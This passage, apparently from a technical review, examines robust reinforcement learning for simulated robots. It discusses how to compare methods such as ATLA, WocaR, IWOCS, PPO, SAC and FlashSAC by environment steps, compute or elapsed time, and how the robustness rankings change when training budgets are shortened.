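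Changes in mass or friction are different because the best action on ice is not the best action on a dry floor. If a policy's observations don't distinguish the two floors, it has to compromise, however long it trains. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a policy trained over very different dynamics may behave conservatively even on the nominal robot, which has the expected physical parameters. Its natural return is then lower, even if it has found the best compromise.

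Memory can reduce a policy's need to compromise between simulators. When Andrychowicz and colleagues trained without randomization, policies with and without memory reached the same performance in the same time. With all randomizations, the policy without memory could not solve the task reliably. They thought this was plausibly because it could not adapt to each simulator. After the policy with memory had handled the block for five seconds, its memory contained enough information to predict correctly in 80 percent of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average. A policy without memory cannot use those earlier observations, so longer training is unlikely to make up the whole difference.

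Wide randomization can also prevent learning altogether. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that it can make training diverge, and recommends widening the ranges gradually. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) does this by multiplying every range by a coefficient that increases from 0 to 1. The coefficient goes up by 0.01 when a simulated robot completes an episode without falling and keeps its average velocity error below 0.4 metres per second. Otherwise it goes down by 0.01.

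Reaching the full ranges therefore takes at least 100 successful episodes in each simulated environment. Stopping earlier gives the policy less practice and a narrower range of disturbances, so it may never train on the largest ones used in the test.

### Extra steps with an adversary

Zhang and colleagues trained ATLA for 5 million steps and PPO for 2 million because, in their experience, training against an adversary usually takes longer to converge. Their ATLA runs converged reliably, though they sometimes had to give the agent a larger incentive to explore. Since they chose both budgets, the ratio of 2.5 does not measure how much slower ATLA learns. Even 5 million steps may be too few on Walker2d, where the average return under the RS attack was still rising in the last fifth of training, though it varied a lot between episodes.

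They also report that training plain PPO for longer may slightly improve its natural return but does not affect its performance under strong attacks. This suggests that PPO's low worst-attack return in their experiments is its final level, and that more steps would not make it robust.

An adversary can also use up steps before the agent starts learning from it. In *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021) trained a simulated car to drive on a four-lane highway in light traffic. After 1 million steps, they compared ways of preparing the car for traffic twice as dense, which most of the agents never saw during training.

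One of these was fictitious self-play (FSP), in which the adversary uses a mixture of its latest strategy and the average of its earlier ones. For 1 million steps, the adversary learned to disturb the surrounding cars while the driver's network was frozen, so the driver's test score stayed flat between 1 and 2 million steps. The driver then trained against the adversary for another 1 million steps. A comparison that ended at 2 million steps would have shown no benefit from FSP.

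In another version, the adversary and the driver took turns training for 10,000 steps each. The driver started improving immediately, but it ended up weaker than the driver that had waited. The researchers attribute this to the stronger adversary in the original schedule.

Their own method, EACN, trains no adversary. It uses the driver's value network V to find a small change in the observation x that lowers the expected return:

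$$x'=x-\epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x V(x)}{\lVert\nabla_x V(x)\rVert}.$$

The gradient ∇V points in the direction in which the value rises fastest, so the method moves the state a distance ε the opposite way, to x′. It then changes the positions and speeds of the other cars in the simulator to match x′. This needs a forward and a backward pass through the value network, but no separate training period. Over five seeds, EACN improved the driver almost immediately and did at least as well as training directly in dense traffic. It also converged faster than direct training, possibly because its disturbances became harder gradually.

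Part of EACN's advantage over FSP comes from how the experiment divides the steps. After the shared first million steps, each method had 2 million more, but the EACN driver learned during all of them and the FSP driver during only half. An comparison at equal driver training would therefore match EACN at 2 million total steps with FSP at 3 million. Equal total steps is still the relevant comparison when simulator use is limited, because FSP also needs the adversary's million steps.

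### What theory says about sample requirements

Theorists have asked whether robust learning inherently needs more data. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies problems with S states and A actions. The learner can choose any state and action and draw a random next state from a simulator, which counts as one sample. All samples come from the undisturbed environment, and the learner uses them to find a policy that does well under the worst change in the transition probabilities.

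The set of allowed changes has a size σ. For each state and action, let P⁰ be the undisturbed distribution over next states and P the altered one. Shi and colleagues measure the distance between them in two ways, total variation and chi-square divergence:

$$d_{\text{TV}}=\frac12\sum_{s'}\left|P(s')-P^0(s')\right|,\qquad d_{\chi^2}=\sum_{s'}\frac{\left(P(s')-P^0(s')\right)^2}{P^0(s')}.$$

With a total-variation limit of 0.1, an attacker can move up to a tenth of the probability from some next states to others. The chi-square divergence divides each squared change in probability by the original probability, so it has no upper limit and becomes infinite if the attacker makes a previously impossible next state possible.

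Let η be the allowed difference between the learned policy's value and the best achievable value. For small enough η, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of samples required is

$$n_{\text{standard}}\approx\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\eta^2},\qquad n_{\text{TV}}\approx\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}\,\eta^2}.$$

For chi-square sets, the following number is sufficient:

$$n_{\chi^2}\lesssim\frac{SA(1+\sigma)}{(1-\gamma)^4\eta^2}.$$

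The learner has to look roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 100 steps when γ = 0.99. At that discount, robust learning with a total-variation limit of 0.01 needs about as many samples as standard learning, and with a limit of 0.1 it needs about a tenth as many. With a chi-square limit near 1, it needs about 100 times as many samples as standard learning. Shi and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for a chi-square limit of this size, so a better algorithm could not remove the increase.

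Total variation makes learning easier because the attacker can send the agent to the worst state from anywhere. With σ = 0.1, this can happen about once every ten steps, so the agent's starting state matters less. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst-case values of any two states differ by at most about 10, compared with up to 100 in the standard problem. Values with a smaller spread take fewer samples to estimate. But even the best worst-case value may be low, so a robust policy can be easy to learn and still perform poorly.

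Chi-square sets can make rare events very important. Suppose a robot falls with probability 0.0001 at each step. A chi-square limit of 1 lets the attacker raise this to about 0.0101, or roughly one fall per 99 steps. If the true probability were zero, the attacker could not raise it. The learner therefore has to find out whether a fall is possible, which takes on the order of 10,000 samples. With a total-variation limit of 0.01, the attacker could raise the probability to 0.01 even from zero, so the original value hardly matters.

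With γ = 0.99 and ignoring constants, the chi-square lower bound for robust learning exceeds the standard sample requirement when σ is between about 0.01 and 5 or above about a million. When σ is between about 5 and a million, the gap between the upper and lower bounds is too wide to show whether robust learning needs more samples than standard learning.

*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) proves a result about domain randomization for systems that respond linearly and have a quadratic cost. With a suitable choice of random systems, once there are enough samples, the error shrinks at the same rate as it does for the standard method, which estimates the system and then treats the estimate as exact. The paper conjectures that the number of samples randomization needs to reach that stage lies between the number for the standard method and the number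 for robust control, which plans for the worst system in a set.

### Why the bounds do not settle the matter for deep networks

The bounds of Shi and colleagues grow in proportion to the number of states. Dividing each of Walker2d's 17 observation values into only ten intervals would give 10¹⁷ states. A neural network can learn such a task in a few million steps because experience in one state changes its behavior in similar states. The bounds do not account for this. They also describe the hardest problems in a class, and a particular robot's task may be much easier.

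Their learner can also sample every state and action equally often. PPO and SAC have to reach a state by acting, so a policy that keeps falling over collects little data on walking. A disturbance can make this worse by ending episodes early, or it can help by pushing the agent into states it would otherwise miss.

The disturbances also differ. Shi and colleagues let the attacker change the transition probabilities separately for every state and action, while a heavier leg changes them all together. Attacks on observations do not change the transitions, so the bounds do not cover them.

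Finally, their learner builds a table of estimated transition probabilities and calculates the worst case from it, which takes computation but no further samples. ATLA and FSP have no such table, so they have to find damaging disturbances by running an adversary in the simulator. The bounds don't count the simulator steps this takes.

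## Should runs be matched by environment steps, by compute or by time?

ATLA uses extra simulator steps, SA-PPO uses more compute per update, and domain randomization mostly needs a longer run, so each matching rule favors different methods. The right quantity to match depends on which resource is scarce for the people who will train the policy.

| Matching rule | What it measures | What can still differ | Where it fits |
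|---|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | Experience | Computation between steps, running time | Physical robots, slow simulators |
| Device-hours | Use of processors | Steps, type of processor, time to finish | Rented hardware |
| Elapsed time | Time from start to finish | Steps, number of processors | A deadline |

A step limit suits physical robots because every step takes real time, wears out parts and may end in a fall that someone has to clear up. At 20 actions per second, 2 million steps would take about 28 hours and 5 million about 69 hours, not counting resets. The slowest and fastest robust methods that Liang and colleagues timed on Hopper differ by about 2.5 milliseconds per step, or 1.4 hours over 2 million steps. Matching by steps would therefore ignore only a small part of the total time on the robot. A step limit also suits simulators that are slow because they render camera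 images or calculate many contacts between objects.

MuJoCo's walkers are quick to simulate, so most of a run's computation can happen between environment steps. Matching runs by steps then fails to account for much of the computation that a robust method adds.

Device-hours are a suitable measure for rented hardware because a rented graphics processor costs the same whether it is calculating or waiting for the simulator. They therefore predict the bill better than a count of arithmetic operations does. If a method halves the running time by using four processors instead of one, the bill doubles. Device-hours do not distinguish between old and new processors, so runs on different types need to be compared by the money spent instead.

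Matching runs by elapsed time helps someone who has to choose a working program by a deadline. The result is harder to interpret for someone studying the algorithms, because better programming alone can change which of two methods ranks higher.

### Converting steps into hours on Hopper

Liang and colleagues report both steps and hours for five robust methods, all on the same model of graphics card, the GeForce GTX 1080 Ti. If a method's speed stays constant during training, the number of steps it completes within a time limit T is

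$$N(T)=T\times\frac{N_{\text{published}}}{T_{\text{published}}}.$$

WocaR has the shortest run on Hopper, at 2.3 hours, so the table below uses that time as the limit. The last column shows how long each method would take to complete WocaR's 2 million steps.

| Method | Published run | Hours per million steps | Steps in 2.3 hours | Time for 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3.0 h, 2 million | 1.50 | 1.5 million | 3.0 h |
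| ATLA-PPO | 5.6 h, 5 million | 1.12 | 2.1 million | 2.2 h |
| PA-ATLA-PPO | 5.2 h, 5 million | 1.04 | 2.2 million | 2.1 h |
| RADIAL-PPO | 3.2 h, 4 million | 0.80 | 2.9 million | 1.6 h |
| WocaR-PPO | 2.3 h, 2 million | 1.15 | 2.0 million | 2.3 h |

With a limit of 2.3 hours instead of 2 million steps, RADIAL trains for about 44 percent more steps and SA-PPO for about 23 percent fewer. The change hardly affects the comparison between WocaR and ATLA, because the two take almost the same time per step.

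WocaR therefore takes less time to run than ATLA only because it stops after 2 million steps instead of 5 million. This is a useful speedup only if ATLA needs the additional 3 million steps to become robust, which we can't tell from the running times alone.

Liang and colleagues also say that WocaR takes less than half as long as the ATLA methods and RADIAL in the smaller environments. Their Hopper figures support this for the ATLA methods but not for RADIAL. WocaR takes 41 percent as long as ATLA, 44 percent as long as PA-ATLA and 72 percent as long as RADIAL.

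The paper's list of settings implies that RADIAL ran for only 2 million steps. If so, it would complete 1.4 million steps in 2.3 hours, the fewest of the five methods, and matching runs by time would penalize RADIAL most instead of favoring it most.

ATLA's 5.6 hours include the adversary's steps, however the authors counted them, so a time limit treats it fairly.

On Ant, the same conversion gives SA-PPO the most training instead of the least. With WocaR's 8.7 hours as the limit, SA-PPO would complete about 9.8 million steps, RADIAL 8.5 million, WocaR 7.5 million, PA-ATLA 7.1 million and ATLA 6.8 million. A conversion rate measured in one environment therefore cannot be applied to another.

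The figure of 8.7 hours comes from Liang and colleagues' table, but they write in the text that WocaR needs only 4 hours on Ant and the ATLA methods at least 7. The table is more likely to be right. It lists 12.8 hours for ATLA, which fits the 32 percent saving on Ant that they report elsewhere. Four hours would also mean that WocaR ran more than twice as fast per step on Ant as on Hopper, even though Ant has ten times as many inputs. The difference matters if WocaR's time is used as the limit, because SA-PPO would complete only about 4.5 million steps in 4 hours.

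All these conversions assume a constant speed. That is reasonable for a rough calculation, but a run's speed can change as episodes get longer or as other jobs start on the same machine. Cutting a run short may also stop it before its disturbances reach full size. WocaR, for example, increases them gradually during training.

### A robust method that needs twice the hours for the same samples

The Hopper timings don't include a standard method, but *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) reports timings for one. An MDP, or Markov decision process, describes a task mathematically by its states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. The paper's method, Incremental Worst-Case Search (IWOCS), makes a policy robust to changes in physical parameters such as mass and friction. It trains a series of ordinary SAC agents, each in a simulator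 with fixed physics, rather than training an agent and an adversary together.

IWOCS starts with a default policy trained by domain randomization. It then searches for the physical parameters under which this policy does worst, fixes the simulator at those values and trains a new SAC agent there. It repeats the process by searching for the worst parameters for the combined policy.

Each agent estimates the return from the action it would take, and the combined policy follows the agent with the lowest estimate. This in effect assumes the worst possible physics. The combined policy uses only agents that trained on states similar to the current one. If there are none, the default policy acts.

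In the tests with two uncertain parameters, the default policy trains for 1.6 million steps and three SAC agents train for 0.8 million each, 4 million in total. With three uncertain parameters, the default policy gets 1.8 million steps and there are four agents, for a total of 5 million. Zouitine and colleagues timed this against plain SAC with the same number of samples on the same desktop computer:

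| Environment | SAC, 2 parameters | IWOCS, 2 parameters | SAC, 3 parameters | IWOCS, 3 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 18 h | 36 h | 22.5 h | 40 h |
| HalfCheetah | 20 h | 38.5 h | 25 h | 41 h |
| Walker | 19 h | 40 h | 24 h | 45 h |
| Hopper | 20 h | 38 h | 25 h | 47 h |
| HumanoidStandup | 18 h | 40 h | 22.5 h | 48 h |

IWOCS takes between 1.6 and 2.2 times as long as SAC. If it ran at constant speed on Ant with two parameters, it would complete about 2 million steps under an 18-hour limit. That is enough to train the default policy and half of the first SAC agent, so almost none of the worst-case training would happen.

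Part of the additional time probably comes from simulator steps outside the sample budget. Training the policies uses all of the 4 million and 5 million samples, so these figures seem to leave out the searches for the worst parameters. Each search tries 100 settings in each of six generations, and IWOCS repeats it for ten values of the threshold that decides when an agent may take part. The ten searches together try 6,000 settings, each needing at least one episode. At 1,000 steps per episode, they take at least 6 million steps, more than the whole training budget.

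Three such searches would take 18 million steps. If they explained all of the additional 18.5 hours on HalfCheetah, each step would take about 3.7 milliseconds, a plausible speed for running policies without updating them. However, IWOCS also trains additional networks, so the searches may account for only part of that time. Either way, "the same number of samples" counts only training samples, and the robust method probably used the simulator several times as much.

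The additional resources did improve robustness. Zouitine and colleagues tested each policy over a grid of physical parameters, and IWOCS had a better worst-case score than plain SAC in all ten settings. Its advantage over other robust methods is less clear. They also compared it with M2TD3, a robust method in which an adversary learns to choose the physical parameters. Scores were scaled so that the standard method TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1. IWOCS averaged 1.88 over eleven tests, but the average falls to 1.08 without two Hopper tests, where it scored 6.34 and 4.64.

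That comparison also holds only for equal training samples. Zouitine and colleagues took the M2TD3 results from an earlier paper, so they have no running time for it on their computer. If M2TD3 runs twice as fast, an equal-time comparison would give it twice as many steps, and an average advantage of 0.08 could easily disappear.

### PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 by interactions and by time

The ranking of standard methods can also depend on the unit used to match runs. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) compared PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 on 18 simulated control tasks, including walking, balancing a pole and spinning an object with a finger. Each algorithm had six training runs per task. TD-MPC2 learns a model of the environment and uses it to plan ahead before each action.

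SAC and TD-MPC2 generally reached strong performance in fewer environment steps than PPO. The difference was especially clear on the tasks of reaching for a small target, spinning an object and making a two-legged walker stand. All three algorithms ended with similar returns on some tasks, while SAC or TD-MPC2 stayed ahead on others.

PPO often reached strong performance in the least elapsed time, most clearly in spinning the object and in making a simulated cheetah run. On the spinning task, comparing the same training runs by time instead of interactions therefore reverses the result, because SAC and TD-MPC2 need fewer interactions than PPO but more time.

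PPO took less time because it collected experience from 2,048 simulated environments in parallel, while SAC and TD-MPC2 used one environment each, as in their standard configurations. If PPO needs 20 times as many interactions as SAC but collects and processes them 100 times as fast, it finishes in a fifth of the time.

Hamed and colleagues describe this as a comparison of common configurations and leave parallel versions of the other methods to future work, so it doesn't show that PPO is inherently faster. The simulator they used, MuJoCo XLA, can run many environments together on a graphics processor, and running one at a time leaves most of that capacity unused.

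In *FlashSAC*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) test FlashSAC, a version of the off-policy method SAC that uses 1,024 parallel simulated environments. They trained it to make a humanoid robot walk, with heavily randomized physics, and compared it with PPO under the same rewards. FlashSAC needed about 20 minutes of training before the policy walked stably on the physical robot on flat ground, and PPO needed about 3 hours. For climbing stairs, FlashSAC needed about 4 hours and PPO nearly 20.

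This reverses the order that Hamed and colleagues found with a single environment. It is good evidence that a comparison of PPO and SAC by time depends on the configuration as much as on the algorithm. Parallel simulation may not explain the whole reversal, because FlashSAC also has a larger network, a different update schedule and several changes that stabilise training.

Kim and colleagues trained FlashSAC for 50 million steps and PPO for 200 million on simulators that run on graphics processors. They estimate that PPO's runs took about three times as much compute, so FlashSAC used about a third more compute per step. FlashSAC was slightly better than PPO on tasks with few inputs and motors, and much better on dexterous hands and humanoids.

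Hamed and colleagues estimated the times in their plots by multiplying the number of interactions by the average time per interaction, measured over part of training, rather than logging the time of every run. On the logarithmic axis they use, this only shifts a method's learning curve sideways. The plots therefore cannot show that some runs were slower than others, and they probably leave out startup time.

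The other weakness is that the two sets of plots highlight different results. The interaction plots show the average of six runs, while the time plots show the best run in bold and the others faintly. A reader who compares only the bold curves can't separate the effect of switching from steps to time from the effect of switching from the average to the best run. PPO's advantage in time is probably large enough on some tasks that it would still appear in the averages, but plotting the average against time would make the comparison cleaner.

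### Does domain randomization favor one of the three algorithms?

PPO is the usual choice for domain randomization, possibly because other algorithms perform badly when the physics changes. Hamed and colleagues tested this by training all three algorithms with fixed physics and with four increasingly wide ranges. The narrow range multiplied body mass by 0.85 to 1.15, and the widest by 0.5 to 1.8. Damping, motor strength, friction and limb length also varied.

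They tested the policies in 15 simulators with physics close to normal and in 15 with larger changes, for ten episodes in each. In the harder set, for example, body mass was 15 to 30 percent above or below normal. These masses were outside the narrow training range but inside the two widest ones.

Domain randomization helped all three algorithms on some tasks but did not consistently favor any of them. It substantially improved SAC on two of the walking tasks. On the spinning task, narrow randomization worked well for all three, even in harder simulators outside its range. Wider ranges sometimes lowered scores, including in simulators that only the wider ranges covered.

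Hamed and colleagues suggest that training on a wide range of physics makes the task harder to learn and gives the agent less experience with each kind. If so, a longer run might recover some of the lost performance. Their results therefore show only that a wide range does not guarantee better transfer after a given amount of training, not that a narrow range is better in general.

They also selected the best of the six training runs for these tests, so the spread in their plots shows how much a policy's score varies between simulators, not between training runs. An algorithm that succeeds in only one run could look as good as one that always succeeds. The study is good evidence that SAC and TD-MPC2 can benefit from domain randomization, but weaker evidence that they do so as reliably as PPO.

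### Why operation counts and elapsed time can disagree

A processor needs some time to start each calculation, however small it is, and it can do many operations at once only if they don't depend on each other. A simple model of the time for one update is

$$t_{\text{update}}\approx t_{\text{launch}}+\frac{F}{R}.$$

Here t_launch is the fixed time needed to start the calculations, F is the number of operations, and R is the number of operations the processor completes per second.

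Suppose starting an update takes 1 millisecond and the arithmetic for 256 samples takes 0.1 milliseconds. Eight updates with 256 samples each take 8 × 1.1 = 8.8 milliseconds. One update with 2,048 samples takes 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 milliseconds. The eight small updates take almost five times as long, even though both options process the same number of samples with the same number of operations.

The same thing can happen in a search for the worst disturbance. With the figures above, ten search steps in a row take about 11 milliseconds, because each step has to wait for the one before it. One step from each of ten starting points takes about 2 milliseconds, because the processor can handle all ten together. Both searches use the same number of operations, so an operation count doesn't show this difference in time. However, they may not be equally good at finding harmful disturbances, so the faster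 search isn't necessarily better.

FlashSAC's design takes advantage of this. It makes two updates for every 1,024 new environment steps, each on 2,048 samples, a batch size that nearly saturates the graphics processor. That is four samples per environment step, compared with 256 in the ordinary SAC settings described earlier. Its networks have 2.5 million parameters, while Kim and colleagues put the usual size at 0.2 to 0.5 million. Since the arithmetic for each sample grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, FlashSAC's updates take about 5 to 13 times less arithmetic per environment step, despite its larger networks.

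Kim and colleagues also varied the batch size, the network size and the number of updates per step separately, and plotted the results against elapsed time. Within the range they tested, larger batches and larger networks shortened the time needed to reach a good policy, even though each update required more arithmetic. Fewer updates per step also sped up learning.

Matching such methods by gradient updates is even worse. Over 1,024 environment steps, ordinary SAC makes 1,024 updates and FlashSAC makes two. If both made the same number of updates, FlashSAC would get 512 times as much experience.

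Even when two updates have the same name, one can require far more work. Zouitine and colleagues give an example from a small grid world in which the wind has one of 25 strengths. An ordinary update of the value table finds the best action in every state. A robust update also has to find the worst wind for every action. With S states, A actions and a search cost of c for each worst case, one pass through the table takes roughly

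$$C_{\text{standard}}\propto S^2A,\qquad C_{\text{robust}}\propto c\,S^2A.$$

If the program tries all 25 strengths, c is about 25. Zouitine and colleagues plot the error of both methods against the number of passes, and they note that this axis does not represent computing time. IWOCS uses only ordinary passes in this example, so the plot understates its advantage in computing time for the passes. But the axis also omits the test episodes that IWOCS runs to find the worst strength, which number 300 at each of the 25 strengths, or 7,500 per search.

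Operation counts are most useful when large networks account for nearly all the running time and each method keeps the processor busy. They also help show whether better code might make a method faster.

### How to measure training time

The methods have to run on the same hardware, and preferably in the same code library. The timings above come from four kinds of graphics card: the GTX 1080 Ti (Liang and colleagues), the RTX 3090 (Zouitine and colleagues), the A100 (Hamed and colleagues) and the RTX 5090 (Kim and colleagues). Combining their hours in one table would give meaningless results. For example, plain SAC takes 5 hours per million steps on Hopper in the IWOCS timings, while SA-PPO takes 1.5 hours in the WocaR timings, on an older card. SA-PPO is faster here because the algorithms and programs differ, not because robustness speeds up training.

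Zouitine and colleagues avoid this problem by timing their own implementation of SAC against IWOCS, which uses the same implementation. A shared library such as RobustRLlib can do the same for more methods. If one program compiles its calculations in advance and another does not, the difference in time is partly due to the programming rather than the algorithms. Kim and colleagues compile both training and action selection in FlashSAC. They also use lower numerical precision for part of the arithmetic, and this alone saves 5 to 10 percent of the time. A fair test would make the same optimizations available to every method where they work.

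Compilation creates another difficulty because it slows the start of a run. If compilation takes five minutes, it accounts for a quarter of a 20-minute run but less than half a percent of a 20-hour run. Someone with a deadline should include this time, since it is part of the wait for a finished policy. Someone who wants to predict how long a longer run will take should measure the speed after compilation and add the compilation time separately.

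SAC has another kind of warm-up. In the settings of Zouitine and colleagues, it collects 10,000 steps before its first update. A timing test that covers only those steps would include no updates and make SAC look much faster than it is.

Measured times can also be wrong. A program often sends work to the graphics processor and continues before the work is done, so it has to wait for the processor to finish before it reads the clock. Evaluation should be timed separately. Liang and colleagues, for example, attacked some of their policies after every 20 training iterations to draw learning curves, and those attacks are not part of training. It also helps to time several runs, one after another.

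The best number of parallel environments differs between methods. Using 2,048 for every method may hurt one that works best with fewer, while using only one removes PPO's main advantage. When the limit is a deadline, it makes sense to let each method use its best configuration on the same machine. A test of the learning algorithms themselves should also include runs with the same number of environments, to show how much of the difference comes from parallel simulation.

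Splitting elapsed time into interaction (simulation and choosing actions) and updates is also useful. In FlashSAC's parallel setting, an update that takes 20 milliseconds would add only 0.04 milliseconds per environment step, because there are two updates per 1,024 steps. Its single-environment setting has one update per step, so the same update would add the full 20 milliseconds. A faster simulator could therefore speed up the parallel setting considerably but would hardly help the single-environment one.

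The split between interaction time and update time also helps predict whether a ranking will hold in another simulator. Suppose a method with a search needs 1 millisecond of interaction and 3 milliseconds of updates per agent step, while a method that trains an adversary with its own simulator steps needs 2 milliseconds of interaction and 1 millisecond of updates. The adversary method is faster, at 3 milliseconds against 4. If a more detailed simulator makes interaction five times as slow, the adversary method takes 11 milliseconds and the search method takes 8. Someone with only the original totals could not have predicted this reversal. If a program simulates and updates at the same time, however, the sum of the two times is larger than the elapsed time.

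## Does the robustness ranking change when the training budget is cut?

In published results, the ranking of robust methods changes when the longer runs are shortened, but how much it changes depends on the task and the attack. Liang and colleagues provide the largest set of such results. Their main table reports scores for every method at its full budget. On Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the budget is 2 million steps for PPO, SA-PPO and WocaR, 4 million for RADIAL, and 5 million for ATLA and PA-ATLA. On Ant, it is 7.5 million for WocaR and 10 million for the others. A second table reports scores for ATLA, PA-ATLA and RADIAL after only as many training steps as WocaR.

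WocaR has the same scores in both tables because its budget does not change. SA-PPO and PPO do not appear in the second table, but their full budget on the three smaller tasks is 2 million steps, so their scores from the first table still apply. On Ant, neither has a result at 7.5 million steps.

The table below shows the return under the SA-RL attack. Where there are two numbers, the first is at the full budget and the second is at WocaR's budget.

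| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR | 5,365 | 2,390 | 3,770 | 3,822 |
| ATLA | 5,058 → 4,129 | 1,772 → 1,542 | 3,663 → 2,092 | 3,765 → 2,045 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,872 → 4,159 | 1,529 → 1,458 | 3,450 → 2,450 | 3,694 → 2,762 |
| RADIAL | 3,253 → 2,893 | 1,722 → 1,243 | 3,320 → 1,078 | 3,188 → 1,380 |
| SA-PPO | 3,028 | 1,076 | 2,908 | 2,511 (10 million steps) |
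| PPO | −660 | 636 | 1,086 | −872 (10 million steps) |

The second set of results also makes it more likely that RADIAL's full runs on the smaller tasks lasted 4 million steps. If they had lasted only 2 million, there would have been no reason to add a separate 2-million-step result.

### Measuring the change on Walker2d

At full budgets, the robust methods on Walker2d under SA-RL rank, from best to worst, WocaR, ATLA, PA-ATLA, RADIAL, SA-PPO. At 2 million steps, the order is WocaR, SA-PPO, PA-ATLA, ATLA, RADIAL. SA-PPO moves from last to second with the same score of 2,908, because the three methods that had trained for longer all fall below it.

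Kendall's rank correlation puts a number on how similar two orders are. It looks at every pair of methods and checks whether the same one is ahead in both orders. With n methods, C pairs that keep their order and D pairs that reverse, the correlation is

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

The value is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other. Five methods make ten pairs. On Walker2d, SA-PPO overtakes ATLA, PA-ATLA and RADIAL, and PA-ATLA overtakes ATLA. Four pairs therefore reverse and six keep their order:

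$$\tau=\frac{6-4}{10}=0.2.$$

Four of the six unchanged pairs include WocaR, which is first in both rankings. Without WocaR, only two of the six pairs among the other four methods keep their order, and the correlation falls to −0.33. The full-budget table therefore poorly predicts how those four methods rank at 2 million steps.

The correlation ignores the size of each change. It gives the same weight to SA-PPO's move from 412 points behind RADIAL to 1,830 ahead as to PA-ATLA's move on HalfCheetah from 186 points behind ATLA to 30 ahead.

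The same calculation for the other tasks and attacks shows how unusual Walker2d is:

| Task | MAD | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hopper | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Walker2d | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Ant (without SA-PPO) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.0 |

A value of 0.8 means that one pair out of ten reversed, and on Ant a value of 0.67 means that one out of six did. Most values in the table therefore represent only one or two reversals. The value for Walker2d under MAD is negative partly because RADIAL drops from first place to last.

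RADIAL's result on Walker2d looks odd even without an attack. When training is cut to 2 million steps, its natural return falls from 5,251 to 2,143, less than half of what standard PPO earns with the same number of steps. On the other tasks, RADIAL's natural return falls by at most 14 percent. The shorter run on Walker2d may have gone badly, in which case it is weak evidence of how RADIAL usually performs at this budget.

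The ranking by worst-attack return is more stable. At full budgets, the order on all four tasks is WocaR, PA-ATLA, RADIAL, ATLA, SA-PPO, PPO. At WocaR's budget, WocaR and PA-ATLA are still first and second on every task, but ATLA overtakes RADIAL on Hopper and Walker2d, and SA-PPO overtakes both RADIAL and ATLA on HalfCheetah.

### Larger margins for the winner

Cutting the other budgets mainly changes the size of WocaR's lead. On Ant under SA-RL, its lead over ATLA grows from 57 points to 1,777. ATLA loses 46 percent of its return although its training is only 25 percent shorter.

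WocaR's lead over PA-ATLA in worst-attack return also grows when the training budget is cut. On Walker2d, Liang and colleagues report that WocaR gets about 20 percent more worst-attack return than PA-ATLA with far fewer training steps. When both methods train for 2 million steps, the advantage is 37 percent. On Ant, the lead rises from 178 points to 1,399.

The comparison on Ant depends on WocaR having trained for 7.5 million steps. According to the paper's list of settings, WocaR trains for as long as standard PPO in every environment, which would mean 10 million steps on Ant. The main text, the timing table and the table of shorter runs all support 7.5 million, so that number is probably right. If it were 10 million, WocaR would have had a third more training than the methods it is compared with, and part of the 1,777 points would come from the extra training.

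### Does standard PPO overtake the shortened robust methods?

Like SA-PPO, standard PPO benefits from the cut because it already trains for only 2 million steps on the smaller tasks. On Walker2d under MAD, it scores 2,869. The full-length robust methods all beat this score, but the shortened ones fall below it: PA-ATLA scores 2,865, ATLA 2,547 and RADIAL 2,095. PPO's lead is substantial except over PA-ATLA, where it is negligible.

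Under the stronger PA-AD attack, PPO is last again with 804, compared with 1,274 for RADIAL, 1,544 for ATLA and 1,987 for PA-ATLA. The two results are easier to understand if the natural return is separated from the loss under attack:

| Method on Walker2d, 2 million steps | Natural return | Loss under MAD | Loss under PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4,472 | 1,603 | 3,668 |
| ATLA | 2,664 | 117 | 1,120 |

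Without an attack, PPO scores 1,808 points higher than the shortened ATLA policy. The MAD attack removes most of that lead, and the stronger PA-AD attack puts PPO behind. The ATLA policy loses little return under attack, but it has not yet learned to walk well enough to outscore PPO under MAD. If its 2 million training steps include the adversary's, the agent learned from only about 1 million, which would help explain its low return without an attack.

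Walker2d is the only task where PPO beats the shortened methods under MAD. PPO scores 1,410 on Hopper and 1,836 on HalfCheetah, while the lowest shortened scores there are 2,675 and 3,674. On Ant, PPO scores 1,759 even with 10 million steps, compared with at least 3,278 for the robust methods with 7.5 million. PPO may do better on Walker2d because the disturbance limit is smallest there, at 0.05, compared with 0.075 on Hopper and 0.15 on HalfCheetah and Ant. PPO keeps 64 percent of its natural return under MAD on Walker2d but less than half on the other tasks.

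Under random noise, which is milder still, PPO also moves up the ranking on HalfCheetah. It scores 5,486, ahead of all three shortened methods, the best of which is PA-ATLA with 5,076. At full budgets, ATLA and PA-ATLA both score above 6,100. A user who expects ordinary sensor noise and can train for only 2 million steps might therefore do better with PPO than with any of these three methods, although WocaR scores higher than all four, with 5,969.

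### The earlier test of ATLA and PA-ATLA

The four researchers behind WocaR had already tried shorter training in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, where they introduced PA-ATLA. They cut ATLA and PA-ATLA from 5 million to 2 million steps on the smaller tasks and from 10 million to 5 million on Ant. These are the returns under SA-RL:

| Task | ATLA, full | PA-ATLA, full | ATLA, cut | PA-ATLA, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
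| Hopper | 1,772 | 1,529 | 1,172 | 1,119 |
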